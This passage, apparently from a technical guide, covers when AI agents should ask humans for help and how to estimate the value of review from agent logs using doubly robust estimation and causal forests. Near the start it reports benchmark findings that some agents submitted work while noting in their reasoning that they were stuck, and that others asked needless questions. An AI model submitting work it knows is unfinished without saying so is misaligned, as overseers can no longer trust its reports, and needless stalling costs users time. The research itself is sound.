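Models can also ask too often even when they understand the situation. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could identify requests that needed clarification but still asked when they already had good grounds to act.

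On longer tasks, agents have often had the opposite fault. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes HiL-Bench, a test of 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, human annotators made three to five pieces of essential information missing, vague or contradictory. Many of these problems become visible only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague supplies a missing piece only if the question is about that piece.

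The test scores the agent's questions by a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, P, is the share of those questions that concern a real gap, and recall, R, is the share of gaps the agent asks about. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An analyst who took the absence of a request as a sign of confidence would misclassify these cases.

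Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The metric is unlabeled but is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

These scores do not settle whether doubt marks the cases that benefit from review, because asking helps in nearly every case the test includes. Agents can almost never solve the tasks without asking, and the simulated colleague has the answer to every gap. A high score therefore shows that an agent notices missing information, but not that it can recognise when review wouldn't help, as with an ambiguous refund dispute that a colleague would find just as hard.

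In practice, many of an agent's requests for help may concern things only a person can supply. Of the stops by Claude Code that Anthropic classified, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% sought to clarify a vague request, and 12% asked for a missing password or other access. A person can supply a missing password in seconds, and the agent cannot finish without it, so the gain from asking is large however confident the agent is about the rest of the task.

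Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by Cosmic, a software company. It stops more often as tasks get more complex, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data don't include what would have happened without the stops.

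An agent can report different kinds of doubt separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent for one score for how much the user's request leaves open and another for the agent's confidence. If the agent asks for review because the request leaves too much open, the user can probably resolve the doubt. There is less reason to expect this when only the agent's confidence is low.

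### Building the reviewer's accuracy into the rule

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that takes the reviewer into account from the start. An older approach, Chow's rule, passes on every case in which a model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Learning to defer also estimates how often the human expert would be right about a case with the same features x, and passes it on when

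q(x) − p(x) > c,

where c is the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the best rule of this kind doesn't defer wherever the model is most uncertain. With a confidence level of 60%, Chow's rule would send the ambiguous refunds to a person and leave the contract cases with the agent. Learning to defer, with c = 0.05, would do the opposite.

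The method of Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trains two parts, a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that decides which cases go to the expert. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply a similar idea to parts of a case, so that a person judges only some aspects and the AI system judges the rest. In their simplest model, the value of a human judgement on one aspect is

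β² × Var(H⊥).

H⊥ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, Var is how much that part varies between cases, and β is how strongly it is related to the final outcome. If an AI system always scores one point too high, a person adds nothing, because a program can subtract the point. A person adds most where human judgements vary in ways the AI's scores cannot predict and the outcome depends on that variation.

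Tan and colleagues tried this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average score almost as well as judgements on all ten. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers disagreed most worked substantially worse. A language model extracted the human judgements from published reviews, so the accuracy is probably higher than it would be if reviewers had scored each aspect separately.

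When an agent asks a question and then continues the task itself, q also depends on how well the agent uses the answer. On HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked better questions than GLM-5.1 (an Ask-F1 of 43% against 30%), but in the results that Scale Labs discusses, both solved about 20% of the tasks. If the agent often misapplies the reply, estimating only the reviewer's accuracy would overstate the value of asking.

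All these methods need examples of what reviewers achieve on every kind of case, including those the agent now handles alone. The conference data had human reviews of every paper. An agent's log has human reviews only for escalated cases, so a rule trained on it would reflect the agent's choices about what to escalate. In the refund example, a rejector trained on difficulty alone would never send a hard refund to review, because the log shows no benefit for those cases.

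## Doubly robust estimation of the effect of review

Once the refund log has a column for the agent's doubt, comparing cases within each of the three rows is enough. But a real log may hold dozens of features, and few cases will match on all of them. The analyst then has to model how the features relate to either the outcome or escalation, and that model may be wrong. Doubly robust estimation models both relationships and gives the right average effect if at least one of the models is right.

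### Predicting, reweighting and combining

An outcome model predicts the outcome of a case from its features X. The analyst trains one version on the reviewed cases to predict the outcome with review, m₁(X), and another on the unreviewed cases to predict the outcome without review, m₀(X). The average of m₁(X) − m₀(X) over all cases is an estimate of the average effect of review. In the refund example, correct predictions average 0.856 with review and 0.770 without, and the difference of +0.086 is the true effect. Wrong predictions usually make the estimate wrong.

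A propensity model, ê(X), estimates the probability that a case with features X goes to review. The analyst can use it to reweight the outcomes in the log instead of predicting the missing ones. Each reviewed case gets a weight of 1/ê(X). With the true propensities, the 60 reviewed easy refunds count ten times each and represent all 600 easy ones, while the 180 reviewed doubtful refunds count 1.11 times each and represent all 200 doubtful ones. The reweighted cases have the same mix as the whole log, and their success rate is 0.856. Each unreviewed case gets a weight of 1/(1 − ê(X)), which gives a success rate of 0.770. Both estimates depend entirely on the accuracy of the propensities.

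Doubly robust estimation starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct them. The score for one case is

Γ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D × (Y − m₁(X)) / ê(X) − (1 − D) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − ê(X)),

and the estimate is the average score over all cases. For a reviewed case, Y − m₁(X) is the error of the prediction, and dividing it by the propensity scales it up to represent similar cases that nobody reviewed. Statisticians call this method augmented inverse probability weighting.

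The correction can make up for even a useless outcome model. For example, a model that predicts 0.8 for every refund, with or without review, gives an estimated effect of zero on its own. With the true propensities, the corrections are as follows.

| Kind of case | Cases × average error ÷ propensity, reviewed | Cases × average error ÷ (1 − propensity), unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 × 0.16 ÷ 0.1 = 96 | 540 × 0.15 ÷ 0.9 = 90 |
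| Hard, agent confident | 60 × 0.00 ÷ 0.3 = 0 | 140 × (−0.10) ÷ 0.7 = −20 |
| Hard, agent doubtful | 180 × (−0.20) ÷ 0.9 = −40 | 20 × (−0.50) ÷ 0.1 = −100 |
| Total | 56 | −30 |

Dividing these totals by 1,000 cases raises the success rate with review from 0.8 to 0.856 and lowers the rate without review from 0.8 to 0.770. The estimated effect of review is again +0.086.

### Why one correct model is enough

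Consider all the cases that share some features X, and write μ₁(X) for their true average outcome with review. A share e(X) of them goes to review. Under unconfoundedness, the reviewed ones are typical of the group, so their average outcome is μ₁(X) and their average prediction error is μ₁(X) − m₁(X). The part of the score that concerns review then has the expected value

m₁ + (e/ê) × (μ₁ − m₁) = μ₁ + (e − ê) × (μ₁ − m₁) / ê.

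The last term is the error, which is zero if the propensity model is right (ê = e) or the outcome model is right (m₁ = μ₁). The same steps for the part without review give an error of (ê − e) × (μ₀ − m₀) / (1 − ê), which is zero if ê = e or m₀ = μ₀. Averaging over X completes the proof.

If the predictions are correct but the propensities are wrong, say 0.3 for every refund, the estimate is still +0.086. The prediction errors average zero in each row, so they add nothing to the estimate whatever the weights. If every prediction is 0.8 and every propensity is 0.3, both models are wrong and the estimate is −0.169. This matches the earlier simple comparison because equal weights leave the mix of cases in each group unchanged.

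An operator deciding whether to keep granting requests needs the effect among reviewed cases, for which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, give a similar score:

[D × (Y − m₀(X)) − (1 − D) × (Y − m₀(X)) × ê(X) / (1 − ê(X))] / P(D = 1).

The doubly robust estimator of the effect among reviewed cases doesn't need a prediction of the outcome with review, because the log records that outcome for every reviewed case. With the true propensities and a prediction of 0.8 for every refund's outcome without review, its estimates average +0.202, the correct effect among the escalated refunds.

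If an experimenter sets the propensities, the propensity model is correct by design, and the outcome model only makes the estimate more precise. Sawarni and colleagues use the method this way. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings this can save when a language model rates every item and people rate a random sample. If the language model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 from the language model are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. An operator who pays staff to judge whether past refunds were correct could reduce their work in the same way.

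### Machine-learned models and cross-fitting

With dozens of features, an analyst will probably use machine learning for both models. Methods such as random forests and neural networks smooth their predictions to avoid fitting random noise. The smoothing causes errors that shrink slowly as the log grows, and these errors carry over into an estimate made from predictions alone.

In the doubly robust score, the two models' errors multiply. If predictions and propensities are each off by about 0.1, the product is about 0.01, before dividing by the propensity. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the two models' typical errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of cases. This holds if each error shrinks slightly faster than N^(−1/4). For 10,000 cases, 1/√N is 0.01 and N^(−1/4) is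 0.1, so neither model has to be very accurate. A good model can also make up for a poor one. If the propensities are known, the predictions only have to approach the truth, however slowly.

The argument fails if a model is trained on the same outcomes it predicts. A flexible outcome model tends to make predictions for its training cases that are too close to their observed outcomes. In the extreme case, it fits every outcome exactly, so every prediction error is zero and so is the correction.

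Cross-fitting ensures that no case is scored by models trained on it. The analyst divides the log at random into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them and computes scores for the cases in the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages all the scores to get the estimate. Decision points from the same run should stay in the same part because they share a customer and an outcome. In a small log the result can depend on the random division, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with new divisions and reporting the median.

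A simulation in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) tests the effects of the doubly robust score and cross-fitting separately. Over 10,000 repetitions, estimates using only predictions had a bias of 595 even with cross-fitting, about as much as they varied by chance. Estimates using only weighting had a bias of 756. The doubly robust score reduced the bias to 142 without cross-fitting and to 47 with it. With both the score and cross-fitting, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time, compared with 83% to 85% when cross-fitting was used with only predictions or only weighting.

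The standard error for these intervals is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N. For the 1,000 refunds, when both models are correct, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.15. The operator would learn that review helps, but not whether it prevents closer to 3 or 15 errors per 100 cases.

### When both models are slightly wrong

Doubly robust estimation grew out of research on missing data, since the outcome a case would have had under the other treatment is missing. Survey statisticians published a similar correction in 1976 for surveys whose designers knew each person's chance of selection. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed a general form of the method in 1994. In 2005 Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use, arguing that they give an analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences".

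Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this advice in a case where both models are wrong but look trustworthy. They simulated a population with a mean of 210, hid about half of the outcomes, and gave the analyst distorted versions of the features that determined both the outcomes and which ones were hidden. Each wrong model's results still had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right model. In samples of 1,000, the mean estimated from a simple regression's predictions was off by 0.84 on average. The standard doubly robust estimator, which combined the same predictions with the wrong propensities, was off by 21. A few extreme samples account for much of that average, but the doubly robust estimator's median error was also larger, at 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the regression. When either model was right, the doubly robust estimator's bias almost disappeared.

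The refund example can behave in the same way. In the table below, every prediction starts at 0.8 and every propensity at 0.3, and both models then move towards the truth. At half the original distance, for instance, the propensity for doubtful refunds is 0.6, while the true value is 0.9.

| Distance of both models from the truth | Predictions alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.000 | −0.169 |
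| Half | +0.043 | +0.009 |
| One tenth | +0.077 | +0.080 |
| None | +0.086 | +0.086 |

The correction makes the estimate worse when the models are poor and better when they are good. Between the second and third rows, the error of the corrected estimate falls from 0.077 to 0.006, while the error of the predictions alone falls only from 0.043 to 0.009. An operator therefore can't assume that adding a propensity model will improve the estimates from a mediocre outcome model.

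Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, attributed the failure of doubly robust estimation in Kang and Schafer's test to extreme weights. In one sample, the wrong propensity model gave one observation a weight of 17,068 when the correct weight was about 39, and the doubly robust estimate was −2,213 when the true mean was 210. They also argued that the test happened to suit regression. When they swapped the observed and hidden outcomes in the same simulated population, regression was off by about 5, and every doubly robust estimator they tried beat it.

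Some versions of the method are much less sensitive to extreme weights. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but the basic formula can give an estimate outside that range. Robins and colleagues tested versions that keep the estimate within the possible range. In samples of 1,000 from the original test, these reduced the mean squared error from about 7,000 to between 8 and 15, though regression still did better, at 2.9. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggested using predictions alone where the propensity is very small and the doubly robust formula elsewhere. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, welcomed that idea and accepted that doubly robust estimators often work well. They thought either approach can succeed with care but can fail if the analyst ignores signs of a bad fit.

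Extreme weights are likely when an agent decides when to ask. In the refund example, only 20 of the 200 doubtful cases went without review, so each counts ten times. If one of them had ended differently, the estimate would have moved by 0.01. If the agent had asked about 198 of the doubtful cases instead of 180, the remaining two would count a hundred times each, and the margin of error would grow from 0.06 to about 0.13, too wide to tell the effect from zero. An agent that asks more consistently when it is in doubt leaves fewer unreviewed cases from which to estimate what would have happened without review.

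An analyst should therefore look at the largest weights before trusting an estimate. Robins and colleagues also suggest fitting several outcome models and several propensity models and computing the estimate for every pair. If an outcome model is right, changing the propensity model should make little difference to the estimate, so large changes suggest that the outcome model is wrong.

### Features the log does not record

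Double robustness protects against wrong models of recorded features. It gives no protection against features that the log doesn't record.

If the operator deletes the column for doubt, the analyst can still model the remaining data perfectly, so the correction has no error to remove. The estimate is +0.006, the same wrong answer that comparing cases of equal difficulty gave earlier. The proof fails because it assumes that the reviewed cases are typical of those with the same recorded features. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that without unconfoundedness, their method measures only an association.

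Agreement between different models does not rule out bias from unmeasured differences between the groups being compared. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much access to a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan offered by employers, adds to a household's financial assets. They fitted the models in seven ways, including random forests, neural networks and combinations of methods, and their doubly robust estimates all fell between $6,830 and $8,105. This suggests that the choice of model mattered little. But interpreting these estimates as the effect of access relies on an argument by Poterba and colleagues that when these plans were new, people chose jobs for the income and not for the plan, so workers with similar incomes and other job-related features were comparable. If savers had sought out employers with good plans, all seven estimates could have been too high.

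An operator needs a comparable argument about why the agent asks for review. If the agent must ask whenever a refund exceeds a fixed limit, the argument is easy, but overlap fails because the refund's size determines whether it is reviewed. If the agent decides when to ask, the operator would have to show that the log records everything in the conversation that both prompted the request and affected the result. Otherwise, the analyst can only bound how far the missing features could shift the estimate.

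### Effects for different kinds of case

If the log contains the necessary features, an analyst can also use the scores to estimate where review helps most. The proof holds at each value x of the features, so when either model is right, the expected score of a case with features x is the conditional effect τ(x). The analyst can therefore estimate τ(x) by regressing the scores on the features. Kennedy analyses this procedure, the DR-learner, in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020).

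In the refund example, the regression amounts to averaging the scores in each row, which gives 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30. The final regression can use fewer features than the two models do. An operator may want a rule based on difficulty alone, perhaps because the agent's doubt becomes clear only late in a run. Averaging the same scores by difficulty gives 0.01 for easy refunds and 0.20 for hard ones, whereas comparing cases by difficulty without using doubt in the models gave zero for the hard ones. So an analyst needs the agent's doubt to remove the confounding, even if the final rule does not use it.

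A simpler method is to subtract m₀(X) from m₁(X) for each kind of case. One drawback, according to *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020), is that each model is fitted to predict an outcome well, not the difference between two outcomes. The chance of a correct refund may depend in complicated ways on the product, the customer's language and the complaint history, while the benefit of review depends mostly on whether a reviewer can open the contract. The DR-learner can fit a simple regression to the effect even when the outcome models are complicated. Its error exceeds that of an analyst who knows the true outcome and propensity models by at most an amount that depends on the product of the errors in the two estimated models. For this guarantee, Kennedy uses separate parts of the data for the outcome model, the propensity model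 and the final regression.

A single case's score reveals almost nothing about the effect of review on that case. The effect on one refund can only be −1, 0 or 1, but with both models right, a doubtful refund that the agent settled alone scores −6.7 if the agent was correct and +3.3 if it was wrong. An operator who ranked cases by their individual scores would therefore be ranking them mostly by chance. Only averages over many similar cases are informative, and with dozens of features, the analyst must first find groups of cases that benefit similarly from review. Causal forests are a method for finding such groups.

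## Causal forests: finding the cases where review helps

A random forest is a prediction method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups, or leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refund exceeds $200. An ordinary forest groups cases with similar outcomes. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2018) adapted the method to group cases in which a treatment has a similar effect, and called the result a causal forest. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) describes a broader version, available in the free software package GRF.

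### How a forest estimates the effect for one case

The analyst first removes the parts of the outcome and the review decision that the recorded features predict. One model, m(X), predicts each case's outcome without using whether it was reviewed, and another, e(X), predicts its propensity for review. Subtracting these predictions leaves an outcome residual, Y − m(X), and a review residual, D − e(X). In the refund example, 90% of the doubtful refunds are reviewed, and 57% of all doubtful refunds end in a correct decision. The reviewed refunds have a review residual of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and an average outcome residual of 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03. The unreviewed refunds have residuals of −0.9 and −0.27. In both groups the outcome residual is 0.3 times the review residual, and 0.3 is the effect of review.

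For any group of cases, the estimated effect is the slope of the line that best fits outcome residuals to review residuals. Using residuals helps when a group still mixes different kinds of case. Suppose the log records the agent's doubt, but a tree has so far separated only easy refunds from hard ones. A raw comparison of the hard refunds gives an effect of zero, as before, while the slope gives 0.16. The true average is 0.20. The slope is too low because it gives more weight to cases with propensities near one half, and here those are the cases where the agent is confident, which gain less from review.

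In simulations by Athey, Tibshirani and Wager with both confounding and varying effects, subtracting the predictions first cut the forest's mean squared error by 52% to 63%. Without confounding, it made almost no difference.

Next, the software grows the trees. It draws a random part of the log and tries many ways of dividing it in two. It keeps the division with the largest value of

(n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (τ₁ − τ₂)²,

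where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two branches, n is their total, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects in them. The first factor favours branches of similar size. Dividing the 1,000 refunds by difficulty gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.16 − 0.01)² = 0.005. Separating the doubtful refunds from all the others gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.010, so a causal tree would start there. An ordinary tree, which compares average outcomes, would start with difficulty. The software then divides each branch in the same way until the branches become too small or further division brings no improvement.

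A search over many divisions will favour some that look good by luck. If the same cases are then used to estimate the effects, the differences between leaves will look larger than they are. Honest trees avoid this by using one set of cases to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effects. By default, GRF draws half the log for each tree and splits that half evenly between the two jobs. With 1,000 refunds, each job gets 250, including only about five of the 20 doubtful refunds that weren't reviewed.

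One tree gives unstable estimates, so GRF grows 2,000 by default and uses them to measure similarity. If a new refund lands in a leaf with three logged refunds, each of the three gets a weight of 1/3 from that tree and all other refunds get zero. The average over all trees is the weight αᵢ(x), which is high for logged cases that often share a leaf with the new one. The final estimate is the weighted slope, which Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, write as

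τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) × (Dᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x) × (Dᵢ − e(Xᵢ))².

Here is the calculation for a refund with four equally weighted neighbours.

| Neighbour | Review residual | Outcome residual | Product | Review residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | 0.40 | 1.04 |

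The equal weights cancel, so the estimated effect is 0.40/1.04 = 0.38. All four neighbours have a propensity of 0.6, and the first and third went to review. The two reviewed refunds ended in correct decisions and the other two in wrong ones, so a raw comparison would put the effect at 1. The estimate is much lower because the outcome model gave the reviewed refunds a 70% and a 90% chance of a correct decision, and the others 30% and 10%. If the first two neighbours shared leaves with the new refund twice as often as the last two, the estimate would rise to 0.45.

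### Which features an analyst can use

The forest can use any feature that was fixed before the decision about review. For a step in an agent's run, these might include the tool the agent proposes to use, whether staff could reverse the action, the number of errors so far, and any confidence the agent stated before someone intervened.

The forest's inputs must exclude features that review can change, such as the total number of errors in a run. Review may work by preventing later errors, so a reviewed run with two errors might have had four without review. Comparing it with an unreviewed run that had two errors hides that benefit. Counting only the errors made before the decision point avoids the problem.

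Text inputs need particular care because a summary written after the run may reveal how it ended. Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, trained causal forests on text that AI agents had gathered about the settings of field experiments. They describe two ways later information can get in. The agent may retrieve a document from after the treatment, or the encoder, the model that turns text into numbers, may have learned about later events in training. Changing the encoder significantly altered the ranking of who benefited, even with the same text. Their tests on clean historical text found no sign that encoders trained after an event leaked knowledge of it. But an operator who trains an encoder on old chats and their outcomes could cause such a leak, even if every new input stops at the decision point.

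Like the final regression in the DR-learner, the forest can use fewer features than the outcome and propensity models. Athey and Wager first trained a trial forest on all features, then trained the final forest only on those the trial forest had used often, so that more of its splits would use the most important features.

As with cross-fitting, decision points from the same run should stay together. Athey and Wager show why with simulated data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, based on a real trial of a programme that taught students that intelligence can grow. A forest that ignored schools seemed to find strong variation in the effect, and its estimates had nearly six times the variance of those from a forest that sampled whole schools. When they tested forests that ignored schools on schools left out of training, the evidence of variation almost disappeared, because the forests had learned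 peculiarities of individual schools that mostly didn't apply to new ones. An agent's runs could mislead an analyst in the same way, for instance if one run with an unusual customer supplies ten decision points. GRF can sample whole groups and estimate each case's effect only from trees that used no data from its group. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes this option for trials that randomise groups.

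### Checking whether the estimated variation is real

A forest's estimates will vary between cases even if review helps every case equally. One can test for real differences by splitting the cases at the median estimate and comparing the average doubly robust scores of the two halves. These scores are better than the forest's own slopes because they weight every case equally. For the hard refunds, they would give 0.20 instead of 0.16. In the school data, the difference between the halves was 0.053, with a margin of error of 0.071, so Athey and Wager could not rule out that the effect was the same in both.

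A finer version uses several groups. Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, applies it to an experiment with 722 people in a programme that guaranteed disadvantaged workers a temporary job. A causal forest sorted them into fifths by predicted benefit. From the lowest fifth to the highest, the estimated effects on annual earnings were −$3,720, $1,050, $5,320, −$2,640 and $4,550. One test gave strong evidence that the effect varied between the groups. Another did not reject the hypothesis that the forest had ranked them correctly, even though the estimate for the fourth group was negative. With about 144 people in each group, the estimates are too noisy to show the true order of the groups. An operator with a log of similar size could easily send reviewers to the wrong fifth of cases.

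A calibration test asks whether the differences between estimates are the right size. Write τ̄ for the average of the forest's estimates. The analyst fits

Y − m(X) = a × τ̄ × (D − e(X)) + b × (τ̂(X) − τ̄) × (D − e(X)) + error.

The coefficient b compares the variation in the data with the variation the forest predicted. Athey and colleagues explain in their study of student-aid reminders that a b near 1 means the estimates are well calibrated, and a b near 0 means the apparent variation is spurious. In the school data, b was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, so the variation the forest found may be spurious.

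Athey and Wager then compared schools on two features that the researchers had named in advance. The effect clearly varied with one of them, students' existing beliefs about intelligence (p = 0.003). Testing a few features chosen in advance can reveal differences that a broad search misses, so an operator should write down some likely ones, such as reversibility, before looking at the results.

Operators mostly need to know whether a ranking puts the right cases first. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, measure this by comparing the top-ranked share u of cases with all cases:

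TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect in all cases.

If the operator ranks refunds by their true effects, the top 20% are the doubtful ones, and TOC(0.2) is 0.30 − 0.086 = 0.214. TOC(u) falls to 0.114 at 40% and to zero at 100%. The rank-weighted average treatment effect combines these values into one number. Its simplest form is the area under TOC(u), which is 0.097 for this ranking, 0.070 for a ranking by difficulty alone, and zero for a random one. To estimate these figures from a log, the analyst replaces the unknown effects with doubly robust scores.

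The measure uses only the order of the cases, so an operator can apply it to any rule, including the agent's own doubt, and test directly whether the cases the agent doubts most are the ones that gain most from review. The simple area gives extra weight to the first few cases, which suits an operator with few reviewers. Another version, the Qini coefficient, weights both ends of the ranking equally.

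Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in treatment effects in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, but found robust evidence of it for some campaigns in a large advertising trial. Their method assumes that the ranking was built on different data from the cases used to test it. GRF provides code that trains a forest on half the log and evaluates its ranking on the other half.

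### Turning the estimates into a review rule

Staff may find it hard to apply or audit a ranking that depends on 2,000 trees. Bénard and Josse (2025), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, point out that a causal forest does not show how each feature contributes to the variation, and propose a measure of this. Another solution is a policy tree, a short decision tree whose leaves say whether to review the case. With π(X) = 1 for review and 0 otherwise, the analyst searches for the tree that maximises

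(1/N) × Σ π(Xᵢ) × Γᵢ,

where Γᵢ is the doubly robust score and N is the number of cases. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, show how to learn such rules from observational data under limits on cost or complexity, and prove that in large samples the chosen rule does nearly as well as the best one allowed.

Suppose the refund operator has capacity for 200 reviews per 1,000 cases. A tree that splits on whether the agent is doubtful sends exactly 200 cases to review and adds 60 correct decisions compared with no review. A tree that can split only on difficulty finds 400 hard cases, and reviewing a random half of them adds 40 correct decisions.

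A budget can also move the threshold in a rule. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) gives a synthetic example in which the best rule treats everyone with a positive value of one feature. When fewer than half can have the treatment, the threshold rises. At the earlier figures of $8 a review and a gain of five points, review pays for itself on refunds above $160. An operator with too few reviewers to cover all of those refunds should set a higher threshold.

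A useful benchmark for a rule is to treat the same share of cases at random. Imai applies it to data on 1,911 pupils from an experiment on class size. A rule based on a causal forest put 79% of pupils in small classes and raised maths scores by 2.3 points more than random assignment did (standard error 0.8). For reading, the gain was only 0.3 points, with a similar standard error. Nearly all the benefit of a rule can come from treating more cases, so an operator who skips this comparison may credit the forest with gains that any extra reviews would have produced.

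Choosing the size of the reviewed group by looking at the results also creates false confidence. In Imai's simulations with 2,500 cases, the analyst ranked cases with a causal forest and picked the top share with the best estimated effect. The ordinary confidence limit then held only 72% of the time, compared with 96% for a wider band that allows for the search.

### How accurate the estimates are

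In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) proved that the largest error anywhere in a causal tree can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size N, even N^(−1/100). This can happen even under ideal conditions, when treatment is random and has the same effect on everyone.

When review has the same effect on every case, only chance makes one split look better than another. Chance differences are largest when one branch is tiny, so the tree often cuts off a few cases at the edge of a feature's range and estimates their effect from almost no data. Estimating the effect from fresh cases, as honest trees do, barely helps, because just as few of them fall in that narrow range. The average error can still be small. In simulations with 1,000 cases, the estimates were best in the middle of the range and worst at the edges,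 and they became less accurate as the trees grew deeper. For an operator, the edges may be the largest refunds or the longest runs, where a wrong decision about review can do the most harm.

The theorem concerns single trees with no rule against lopsided divisions. Wager and Athey's guarantees for forests, like those of Athey and colleagues, require every division to leave at least a fixed fraction of cases in each branch. GRF sets this minimum at 5% by default. In a causal forest, GRF measures a branch's size by how much review varies within it and also requires a minimum number of treated and untreated cases in each branch. These rules prevent the most lopsided divisions.

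Cattaneo and colleagues answer that such rules change the method. A tree with a minimum leaf size may need several splits to isolate a small group that an unrestricted tree could separate in one, and in practice the minimum rarely grows with the sample as the theory would require. According to GRF's guide, honest leaves can also end up smaller than the minimum, because the software refills them with new cases after choosing the splits. The criticism is weaker for a forest with these safeguards than for a single tree, but it is still a good reason to distrust a precise estimate for an unusual case.

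Honesty can make a forest less accurate because it leaves fewer cases for finding the groups. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) compared forests with and without honesty on 7,004 partly simulated datasets, each with 4,000 training cases and randomly assigned treatment. The forest without honesty was more accurate in about three quarters of the datasets. To match it, an honest forest needed up to 27% more data where effects varied strongly, but about 7% less where the variation was hardest to detect.

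According to GRF's guide, honesty can hurt in very small datasets because too few cases remain to choose good divisions. Hou and Fernández-Loría's results suggest that honesty is most useful when the signal is weak, which is common in small datasets. An operator with a short log therefore has reasons both for and against honesty, so it is sensible to try both kinds of forest and compare them on held-out cases. Hou and Fernández-Loría still favour honest forests for confidence intervals and tests, but suggest that an analyst could use a separate forest without honesty for ranking. They add that a causal forest may be the wrong tool when the signal is very weak.

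In their benchmarks, Hou and Fernández-Loría randomly assigned half the cases to treatment. An agent's log contains few doubtful cases that went unreviewed, so estimates from it are less certain than those from the benchmarks.

Even a perfect estimate of the conditional effect is an average over cases with the same features. If review corrects 30 of every 100 doubtful refunds and changes nothing in the other 70, the best estimate the forest can give for each refund is 0.30. Separating the two kinds would require a feature, available before the review, that differs between them.

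### Why a confounded forest can pass every check

All the checks above use the same propensities and outcome predictions as the forest, or scores computed from them. An unrecorded feature that distorts these therefore distorts the forest and the checks in the same way. The table shows what would happen in the refund example if the log were large enough to make random error negligible but did not record the agent's doubt.

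| Quantity | Estimate from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect among easy refunds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effect among hard refunds | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | −19 |
| TOC(0.6), ranking easy refunds first | +0.004 | −0.076 |
| Correct decisions gained from 200 reviews of hard refunds | 0 | 40 |

The forest ranks the easy refunds first and passes every check, but the ranking is wrong. The calibration slope is 1, the ideal value, because the forest and the test both estimate that review helps easy refunds by 0.01 more than hard ones. In fact, review helps hard refunds more, and the difference is 19 times as large. Holding out half the log would not expose the error, since the agent chose which cases to escalate in both halves. A more flexible forest would not help either, because its trees can split cases only by features in the log.

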